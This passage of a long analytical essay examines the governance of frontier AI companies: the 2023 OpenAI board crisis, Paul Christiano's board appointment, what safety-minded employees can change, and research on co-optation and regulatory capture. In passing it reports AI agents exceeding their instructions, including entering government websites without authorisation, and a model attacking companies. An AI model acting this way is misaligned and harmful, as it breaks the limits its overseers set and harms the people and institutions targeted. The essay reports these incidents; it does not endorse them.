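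The directors also explained very little. In their announcement, they said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. Sutskever told staff that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission, but staff who asked what Altman had done wrong got no real answer. In the forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a commenter sympathetic to the board's aims thought the board had probably not given enough evidence to justify accusing him of dishonesty. Others said a proper report, ready on the day of the firing, would have changed the public reaction.

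Toner said the directors told almost nobody beforehand except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them once he knew. Secrecy let them complete the vote, but it left them on the Friday afternoon with no allies among managers, staff or investors, and no prepared case for their decision. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He also thought the process had been rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

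After the board fired Altman, directors pressed him on a call to acknowledge a pattern of deception, according to an account by the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #16*. He replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying this but does not deny it. An admission might have helped the directors if they had made it public at the time.

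The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the affair for the new board. *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, a forum post from March 2024, reproduces the company's summary of the findings. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the earlier board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety or the pace of development, and criticised the directors for moving quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI published only this summary, and the directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement, so the summary is better evidence about the board's legal authority than about Altman's honesty.

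Toner and McCauley rejected the distinction between trust and safety. In *The Economist* in 2024, they argued that a board cannot protect a mission if the chief executive misleads it, and concluded that AI companies could not govern themselves reliably under pressure to make a profit. Their argument is sound within its limits. The board depended on managers for nearly all its information about safety, and directors who can't trust that information can do very little oversight. The published evidence doesn't settle the separate question of whether Altman misled the board badly enough to justify dismissing him.

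If Gwern was right, the directors would have lost control of the board even if they had done nothing, though more slowly and with less publicity. In that case, the attempt to remove Altman had almost no effect on safety-minded people's influence, or even increased it. Altman had to accept an outside review and returned without a board seat, which he regained in March 2024. But the directors had better options than doing nothing. They could have held out for new independent members, or spent some weeks documenting their complaints and talking to senior staff and Microsoft, though that would have risked a leak. Compared with a slower and better-prepared attempt, the one they made probably reduced safety-minded people's influence, because it removed two of them from the board and showed every later director how the staff might respond.

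### Christiano's appointment

Before Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. In 2023 he became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He left the trust in April 2024 to lead AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment in September 2026, it described his government work and his years at OpenAI but did not mention his time as a trustee at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor.

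Christiano's reasons for joining were conditional. He wrote that "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk", and said a developer can, on its own, improve its safeguards, slow down where necessary, share evidence about the dangers, and help write common standards. He was encouraged that other members of the board and its safety committee, the SSC, took the issues seriously. But he thought that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, which a seat at one company cannot provide.

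When Karnofsky's funder joined OpenAI, it said that OpenAI's leaders seemed "highly value-aligned with us". Christiano refused to endorse OpenAI's safety practices and estimated the risk of losing control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, which gives OpenAI much less to advertise.

Reactions to Paul Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board were wary. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026), a French technology report, called it a very political signal, and not a reassuring one. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint from TechCrunch, noted that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, had not commented publicly on that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents. It also doubted that Christiano's promise to stay out of OpenAI matters in his government post would calm people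 who worry about the industry's influence on policy. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) made the job sound bigger than it is by reporting that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. He has no vote on the company's board.

His power lies mainly in the SSC, which can halt a release. In November 2025 it had four members: Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Of the four directors who voted against Altman in 2023, only D'Angelo has kept a seat. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, thought the committee's authority was real but worried that part-time directors under commercial pressure would lack the will to use it. Christiano may add some of that will, but he needs to persuade colleagues with a wider agenda. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune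 (2025), that the committee's work covered the whole range of safety and security issues, not just "existential concerns".

### What OpenAI has done since he joined

OpenAI took two cautious steps within three weeks of the appointment. It paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. On 28 September, it also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

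The evidence that Christiano caused either step is thin, and OpenAI might well have taken both without him. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns about the model, and does not mention the SSC. The training pause was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, so OpenAI had already shown that it would stop for a while after an alarming incident. Altman and other industry leaders were also publicly calling for a slowdown.

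We can infer little from the SSC's silence. It had formally requested two delays before Christiano arrived, and the public learned of them only because Kolter had to testify in Musk's lawsuit. Managers may also hold a model back because they expect the committee to object, in which case there is no formal request to discover.

Christiano has been more visible as a speaker. On Patel's podcast in November, he said AI developers should for now stop improving the algorithms they use to train models, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently broken into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. If the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal the methods and get ahead. He thought fixing the security would take months, possibly six to twelve. Constantin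 also reports that Christiano saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed.

He said all this as a private citizen and did not report the board's views. Still, a sitting director publicly said that his company should halt a central part of its research, which suggests that the seat has not made him noticeably more guarded about the industry as a whole. He admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he did not say where his fellow directors stood. There is no public sign that the SSC has asked for a pause.

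Without Christiano, OpenAI would probably have appointed someone else soon, because its deadline for a second nonprofit-only director was late October 2026. His effect therefore depends on who that would have been. According to Not For Private Gain, the two directors OpenAI had added most recently, David Vélez and Robin Vince, both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. If the alternative was another executive of that kind, Christiano brings the SSC a knowledge of alignment that it would otherwise have lacked, but the gain is smaller if it was another alignment researcher.

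But Christiano's recusal extends to evaluations of competitors' models, so the government's testing centre can no longer use one of its most experienced advisers for the work he knew best. Whether the gain outweighs this loss depends on what the SSC does with his advice. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority, in the annual mission report that the agreements require.

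## What can a safety-minded employee change?

Employees of a frontier developer can influence its safety decisions through their work, what they learn there, and the damage they could cause by leaving together, though they have no vote on what it trains or releases. A job can offer a lot of one kind of influence and almost none of the others.

### The case for taking the job

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the model spec, which describes how the company's model, Claude, should think and behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains why he took the job despite his bleak view of the industry. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's whole future. He also thinks that nobody has an adequate plan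 for building superintelligence, and that the only workable excuse for trying is that somebody else would do it anyway.

Carlsmith believes, without much confidence, that Anthropic does more good than harm. A leading developer can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish what it finds, set an example for its rivals and give governments evidence they will believe, and he thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race. But he is wary of counting on the company to do such things when they would badly hurt its business. That is a large concession, because a long delay or a decision to stop would be among the most expensive things a developer could do for safety.

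Carlsmith separates the effect of the company from the effect of one person in it, so the case for the job does not depend on this judgement. As a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so joining a harmful company does harm. But the employee's own work may do enough good to outweigh that harm. Carlsmith cites Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who do safety research at Anthropic and whose work there seems right to him whatever one thinks of the company. On this view, a job in alignment research is much easier to defend than Jacob Coxon's old job of training larger models.

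Work on the spec also has to matter for safety. Carlsmith argues that it can, because an obedient system could still cause a catastrophe if its instructions were badly written, and because the spec is relevant to other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He gives some weight to the objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would not help much.

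He then takes up several general objections to safety-minded people working at AI companies:

- **The best work is outside.** Some people think the priority is an enforceable agreement to slow or stop AI development, which companies have reason to resist. Carlsmith supports such an agreement, but says its purpose is largely to buy time for research on making AI safe, and somebody has to do that research. Insiders can also help bring restraint about by collecting evidence of danger.
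- **Anthropic already has too many of these people.** If most of the field's talent works at one company, its members may come to share the same mistakes, and governments and nonprofits go short. Carlsmith largely accepts the objection and says he is "biting the bullet".
- **Employees cannot speak freely.** He agreed terms in advance that let him write about most subjects without approval, though he expects social pressure and lack of time to hold him back somewhat.
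- **Joining looks like an endorsement.** He says his choice does signal some approval, since he would be less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. To show how much, he lists his disagreements with the company. He is more worried about misalignment than most of his new colleagues seem to be, and would perhaps have pushed harder for regulation.

The last answer probably works best with readers who already follow these debates, and they have the least need of it. Carlsmith's essay appeared on a forum where people argue about these questions every week, and few legislators will have read it.

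One commenter wrote that the essay reads like a full justification for refusing the job, and that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of opposing the company, for instance by working for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the same considerations differently. The first commenter has a point about alternatives, because leverage depends on what a person would otherwise do. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking about that. His essay therefore shows that a job at Anthropic can do good, but not whether it was the best use of his time.

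### Ten people at a careless company

Carlsmith joined a company with many safety-minded staff, but in *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers a company with hardly any. He imagines a developer in a great hurry whose managers talk about AI risk in general but don't take misalignment seriously, though ten employees do. He thinks it "scarily plausible" that at least one important developer will be like this.

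The ten safety-minded employees have no authority and little goodwill. Shlegeris assumes that the company works like a start-up, where people can begin projects without asking, so they do have some freedom. Managers will tolerate them as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. A safety measure that slows another team's work ends that tolerance. The other team complains, managers who don't believe in the danger have no reason to defend the measure, and the company drops it. A measure also has to fit within the group's own share of computing power, which Shlegeris sometimes imagines as 3% of the company's total. So the measures that survive use few resources and require almost nothing from anyone else, however complicated they are for the ten to run.

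Shlegeris still thinks ten such people could substantially reduce the risk. Outsiders could increase their effect by developing methods that a small team can adopt on a small budget. The ten could also collect evidence of danger to try to change their managers' minds. However, as one commenter pointed out, a careless company may forbid them to publish it.

Several other readers doubted that any measures are both harmless and useful. A commenter drawing on experience at Google wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder. The ten would need to find out what other teams are doing, and those teams would have to stop work to tell them. If the company kept its projects separate, the ten couldn't inspect a risky one themselves and would have to persuade somebody on each team to do it for them. These barriers can arise without anyone intending them.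 The commenter thought that in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, information travels badly unless managers work at it. The one exception the commenter allowed was checking records of how staff had used models, which would disturb other teams only slightly.

Shlegeris and the critic also disagreed about the group's share of the budget. Ten people among 1,000 researchers are 1% of the staff, but one participant had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate to 3%, arguing that managers would approve some obviously sensible requests. The critic estimated about 0.3%, arguing that the company would value the group's work less than other research.

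The largest developers are now larger than the start-up in Shlegeris's scenario. OpenAI had more than 10,000 employees and Anthropic more than 5,500 in July 2026, according to a count from LinkedIn profiles. At that size the critics are probably closer to the truth, and a safety-minded employee needs allies on other teams as much as technical skill. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need political skill that is unusual in their field.

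His argument also affects where people should work. He usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He says the argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, where plenty of others would put sensible measures in place. By that reasoning, one more person at Anthropic, Carlsmith's employer, adds comparatively little to such measures, though it may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

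### The computing power OpenAI promised

OpenAI's Superalignment team started with far more support than Shlegeris's ten. When the company announced the team in July 2023, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, led the team with Jan Leike.

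The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of computing power, which would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the whole four-year promise would come to only 2% of the new total. The team apparently did not get even that. People familiar with its work told Fortune in May 2024 that managers repeatedly refused its requests and that its budget never came near the promised level. A commenter on Shlegeris's post also described the computing power as promised "and then yanked".

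OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after Sutskever left and Leike resigned in protest. By August, around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left, according to Fortune (2024). Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, reports a broader accusation that Sam Altman repeatedly gave low priority to safety commitments he had championed in public.

The team could not enforce its claim because OpenAI had made the promise in an announcement, not a contract. The researchers could do little more than complain or leave. Ten junior employees should not plan on getting 3% when a team led by the chief scientist could not get the budget it was publicly promised.

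Its successors did not last long either. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026 the company disbanded its 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web calls Superalignment's successor. OpenAI has since moved its safety work into its research division, which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defends as a way to embed safety in research. The move could help with the problem Shlegeris's critics described, since safety staff would sit closer to the people whose work they need to see.

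Employees' work has still changed decisions. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, though managers were probably more willing than usual to listen because industry leaders were already calling for a slowdown.

### What insiders know

People who work at a frontier developer see things that outsiders learn late or never. Shlegeris estimated this advantage in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written with a colleague, Anders. He thought that, as an outsider, he would have to see about two and a half months into the future to learn as much that was useful for safety as he would by taking a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. Company staff he asked gave similar figures, though nobody has done a proper survey.

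He also estimated that a technical employee "probably closes more than half" of the information gap between the chief executive and an outside researcher like himself, who talks to company staff all the time and hears a good deal of gossip. A less connected person would gain more from the job. But employees learn mainly about their own company, and only about the parts that managers let them see.

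Shlegeris thinks the most useful inside knowledge is about how the company trains its models to behave, what goes wrong, and how particular managers react to bad news. He thinks early knowledge of what new models can do matters less than it did. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months, but competition has since forced companies to release models sooner. He expects early knowledge to matter more again if one company gets far ahead by automating its own research. That company would be free to keep its best models to itself, and a two-month delay would hide much more progress than it does today.

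Some events of 2026 fit his estimate. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the Hugging Face evaluation on 27 June, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published the first detailed outside account in late August. Google's case suggests a longer delay. According to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese news report, The Wall Street Journal revealed in September that Google's Gemini had attacked three companies in the spring. It is not publicly known how many Google employees knew before then.

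Inside knowledge changes a safety decision only when it reaches somebody who can act on it. An employee can take a concern to managers or the board, or pass information to outside experts. Going to outside experts brings in people the company doesn't pay, but managers can punish an employee for doing it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the end of September or beginning of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* and in posts on X, they gave these accounts:

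- Korbak was the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members involved*, quotes his statement that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard walked him out. He says the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
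- Balesni helped investigate the attack and was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable by people. He says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that he discussed the work with senior managers and board members, who he understood supported it.
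- Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had been using that inbox for recruiting, had already asked the IT department to remove her access, clicked on the message by accident, and told the executive within minutes.

They also deny being the source of an article in The Information about models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such models.

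OpenAI denies punishing dissent. It based the dismissals on what it called a thorough investigation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

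OpenAI has not said which rules they broke, what information was involved or who received it. The three say nobody gave them specifics, and Korbak says he got nothing in writing, so the public has only their recollection of the final conversations. METR knows what Korbak told it but declined to comment. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looked into the matter.

Both accounts could be partly true. The three say that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, for which it had no precedent. While policies are unsettled, an employee can easily do something that managers later prohibit, but it is also easy for managers to enforce a rule only against people who have become inconvenient. Distinguishing these possibilities would require knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information, which nobody has published.

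In an earlier case, an employee also said his company had punished him for something colleagues did routinely. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* gives researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal in 2024. He received an official warning after he sent directors a memo about security. OpenAI dismissed him months later, shortly after he had shown outside researchers a safety document he considered harmless. He said that such sharing was "totally normal" at the time, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

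The dismissals harm safety even if OpenAI was right about all three. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. A careful employee who can't tell which conversations are allowed will have fewer of them. The three asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside organisations, which would be a very small burden on the company. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

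They also feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, NPR reported.

### Staff as a group

A company can replace a few researchers, but it may not survive losing most of its staff. OpenAI's employees used the threat of mass resignation to bring Sam Altman back as CEO in 2023. No group of employees has yet used this leverage to make a frontier developer more cautious.

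The largest collective action on safety has been *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies. It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The signatories warned that automated research might push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on technology and rules to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

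Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count of the signatures from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who had signed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 of about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 of about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 of about 10,200 |

The number of signatories at OpenAI later rose to 394, according to Korbak and colleagues, but that is still under 4% of the staff. In 2023, more than 90% had signed the threat to leave. The low percentages understate the signatories' influence, because a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed, according to Mowshowitz. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

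The signatories also included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* treats these names as the main news. Their support made the statement more persuasive to outsiders, but the statement is weak evidence about whether staff can persuade reluctant managers, because employees were asking the government for something their employers also wanted and nobody threatened to leave.

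The wording had a similar drawback. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, complained that the statement played down the danger. He thought "address emerging risks" could mean either fixing today's security problems or preventing human extinction, depending on the reader. Mowshowitz agreed that it was ambiguous but thought this was right, because fewer people would have signed a stronger statement. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge, so that people who were privately worried would know how many others were. Creating that knowledge may be the statement's main achievement. The statement also spread the word "pacing", which Wang had coined at OpenAI.

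Company leaders soon went further than the statement. The day after it appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement may have made this easier, but Amodei said the Hugging Face attack had convinced him.

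The government was less receptive. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two days after the September call, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that a company that believed its technology was unsafe could just stop without anyone forcing it to. 凤凰网 adds that Kratsios favoured talks with China about shared risks, and that Trump announced an "AI Force" to coordinate responses when AI systems get out of control. Neither would provide the tools the signatories had asked for.

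Kratsios ignores the competitive pressure that the signatories described, but his answer points to people they had not addressed, their own managers. Schulman had already said he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down together without waiting for the government. Staff could demand this and threaten to leave if managers refused. The threat would be most effective coming from the many senior researchers who signed, who could find jobs elsewhere, as Schulman and Leike did when they left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. But researchers who move to a rival continue building frontier models, so the threat gives them more leverage over one company's practices than over the speed of the industry.

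## Do people who join come to think like the company?

A threat to resign is useful only to staff who still disagree with their managers. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, predicted that few people who join a frontier developer will keep disagreeing for long. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She argued that one safety-minded person cannot influence a company of a thousand people that has duties to its investors and is racing its rivals. "The influence goes entirely the other way," she wrote. She called people in these jobs "frogboiled", after the story of the frog that stays in water because it doesn't notice it slowly heating. She thought the process begins before they take the job, since nobody thinking clearly would join an AI company to influence it.

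Elmore admitted that she had left out most of her evidence. She also combines several claims that could be true or false independently. Newcomers might fail to change a company and still not be changed by it, and people who do change might be well aware of it. Sociologists and economists have studied these questions in other organisations for decades, and their findings support some of her claims.

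### Sharing power and sharing its appearance

The US government created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region. Local institutions could have obstructed the new agency, so its leaders brought them into the work and called this a "grass roots" policy. The sociologist Philip Selznick named the process co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). An organisation co-opts critics or outside groups when it absorbs them into its structure to reduce a threat to itself.

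Selznick thought co-optation took two forms, depending on what the organisation needed. According to *Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964), a study of his theory, an organisation uses formal co-optation when it needs to look legitimate or reach the public. The people it brings in get a recognised position and share responsibility for decisions, but have little power to make them. An organisation uses informal co-optation when it has to satisfy groups strong enough to block it. Those groups get real influence over decisions, usually without any announcement.

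At the TVA, local farmers' associations had a recognised role in running the fertiliser programme, but the state agricultural colleges and their ally, the American Farm Bureau Federation, had the real influence. The Federation mainly represented better-off farmers. The influence of these allies led the TVA to side with them against other federal bodies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers, and to give up much of its plan to keep the land around its reservoirs in public hands.

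So influence did not run entirely one way. But the colleges had staff, money and political allies before the TVA approached them, and they could have hurt it by refusing, which the farmers on a local committee could not do. A researcher who joins a frontier developer alone, or a member of an advisory board that exists mainly for publicity, is in much the same position as those farmers. A group of researchers whom the company cannot replace is closer to the colleges. A vote on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also carries power, whatever OpenAI's motive for offering it, because the committee can halt a release.

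Later research has both supported and revised this account. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* tested one part of it with five years of performance data from 500 public organisations, and found that an organisation's outside partners can push it towards serving its more advantaged clients. *Power Plays*, a history of the TVA's early years, puts more weight on open conflict and "ruthless domination". On that reading, the TVA's policies changed more because one side won a fight than because the agency slowly adapted to its partners. Both versions suggest that a safety-minded outsider would benefit from a source of strength outside the organisation.

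### When co-optation works and when it fails

Giving a group's leader a seat on a political body can weaken the group. Using case studies, an experiment and national data, Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, found that local notables in rural China who joined formal political bodies helped the state control their own communities rather than giving villagers a stronger voice. The state could take land and enforce its family planning policy more easily, and villagers were less able to organise against it.

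The parallel with AI is loose, because no AI company has the coercive power of the Chinese state. But it suggests a less obvious drawback of joining. A respected researcher's appointment may reassure legislators, and it may also quieten other safety researchers, who trust the person and would rather not attack a friend's employer. Elmore considers this the real harm. She thinks AI companies keep people in the safety field from speaking out, including people who don't work for them. Some have signed confidentiality agreements, some hope to be hired one day, some need to work with company researchers, and others defer to their friends.

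Co-optation can also defeat its own purpose. *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, by Holdo and Bengtsson, describes the usual theory, in which absorbed critics no longer look independent and lose their legitimacy and political influence. The title refers to cases in which elites prefer not to absorb their critics. A company that wants a credible critic on its board might likewise leave that person free to criticise. If so, Paul Christiano's outspokenness since he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board is good evidence that he has kept his own views, but weaker evidence that those views trouble OpenAI.

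Some opponents resist being co-opted. *Toxic Waste Siting and Community Resistance* (1996), by Murphree, Wright and Ebaugh, describes a failed attempt to co-opt people who objected to a toxic waste site near their homes. The site's promoters tried to channel the objections into an official process, include the objectors in it, and influence which issues seemed important, but the residents kept resisting. Residents in such a dispute still have to live near the site, among neighbours who will ask what they agreed to. Someone who moves to San Francisco to work at an AI company may instead be surrounded mostly by colleagues.

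### Tempered radicals

Meyerson and Scully's *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995) describes "tempered radicals", who are committed both to their organisation and to a cause at odds with its culture. A feminist executive in a company run by men is a typical example. Tempered radicals try to stay without giving up their cause, but colleagues doubt their loyalty and others who support the cause doubt their sincerity.

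Meyerson and Scully warned particularly against waiting to raise a difficult subject until one has earned trust and is senior enough to be heard. By then, years of fitting in may have changed what the person wants to raise, or left them with too much to lose. The alternative they described was to push for small changes from the start, learn the organisation's language without giving up one's own, and keep close ties with people outside who share the cause. Their article describes how people manage this position but does not measure how many succeed.

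Learning a company's vocabulary can also make it harder for people to raise the concerns they joined with. Carol Cohn spent a year among American nuclear strategists in the 1980s and learned their vocabulary so that she could argue with them. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), she reported that it had no word for peace, and that the nearest term was "strategic stability". The more fluent she became, the harder she found it to express the concerns that had brought her there, although she noticed the change and wrote about it in the article. An alignment researcher who spends every day on release thresholds and evaluation scores could have the same trouble asking whether anybody should build the next model.

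### Capture by interest and capture by culture

Directors, trustees and embedded assessors are meant to oversee a company, so research on regulators is relevant to them too. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or other overseer is steered towards the interests of the industry it oversees and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Industries want things only governments can give them, such as subsidies and barriers against new competitors, and can offer votes and money in return. Each firm gains a great deal from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses so little that few bother to object. Stigler tested this on the weight limits American states set for lorries in the 1930s, and found that the limits followed the interests of farmers who owned lorries and of railways that competed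 with lorries.

In Stigler's theory, officials and firms trade favours, so nobody has to change their mind. The theory therefore fits a company's lobbying better than it fits a worried researcher who takes a job and slowly stops worrying.

Carpenter and Moss thought that scholars diagnosed capture far too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they set a demanding test. Anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest required, show that policy shifted from that towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause it. Most accusations against people in AI governance would fail this test. For instance, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to an executive post at the company looks bad, but no one has identified a decision he made as a trustee that served Anthropic at the public's expense, so there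 is no decision to test.

James Kwak's chapter in the same book, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, is closer to Elmore's worry. It tries to explain why American financial regulators had come to share the banks' worldview before 2008, often without expecting to gain personally. Kwak suggests that people more readily accept the opinions of those they see as members of their own group, those with higher status, and those they meet socially. All three factors apply to AI, where overseers and company researchers have often studied together, the companies employ many of the most admired people in the field, and the two groups go to the same parties.

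Kwak conceded that cultural capture is hard to prove, since a regulator persuaded by good arguments from the banks would behave the same way. It is just as hard to prove at a frontier developer, where insiders know things that outsiders don't. A new employee who becomes less worried about misalignment after six months may have seen reassuring evidence, or may have absorbed their colleagues' attitudes. One could compare such employees with embedded assessors, who see some of the same evidence but don't work for the company. If only the employees became less worried, evidence would be the less likely explanation.

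### What the revolving door does to judgement

Economists have looked for regulatory capture by studying the careers of agency staff, who often leave for the firms they used to oversee. Their earlier decisions may show whether the hope of a job affected their judgement.

US patent examiners apparently favored their future employers even before joining them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched decisions on individual patent applications with the examiners' later careers. Some examiners left for law firms that file applications for inventors. While still at the patent office, they had approved applications from those firms roughly ten percentage points more often than expected. They had also been generous to other firms that might plausibly have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Later inventors cited the resulting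 patents less, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through.

By contrast, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, had generally been tougher on defendants if they later joined private firms than if they did not. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by the damages recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the case named the chief executive. The likely reason for the pattern is that law firms want lawyers who have shown they can win. Some groups of lawyers, however, did seem to go easier on defendants.

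Research on banking supervision offers some support for the SEC result. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a large collection of published CVs to follow the careers of American bank regulators. More of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. One would expect this if banks hire people who understand strict rules, but not if they were rewarding leniency.

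Former officials may also be selling access rather than skill. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had worked for members of the US Congress. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost their connection but still knew as much about policy, and their revenue fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year.

These results suggest that the effect of a job prospect on overseers depends on what the future employer wants. A frontier developer presumably wants researchers who can find serious flaws in a model, so an outside evaluator who hopes to work there has a reason to test models well. The developer has much less use for someone known for demanding that governments delay its products. If the analogy holds, hope of a job would soften people's public positions on policy more than their technical findings.

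None of the four studies measured whether people's views changed after they moved to a new employer, so they are better evidence for Elmore's complaint about outsiders who want to stay hireable than for her claim that joining corrupts people. Testing that claim requires looking at what happens inside the companies.

### Selection, equity, friendship and habit

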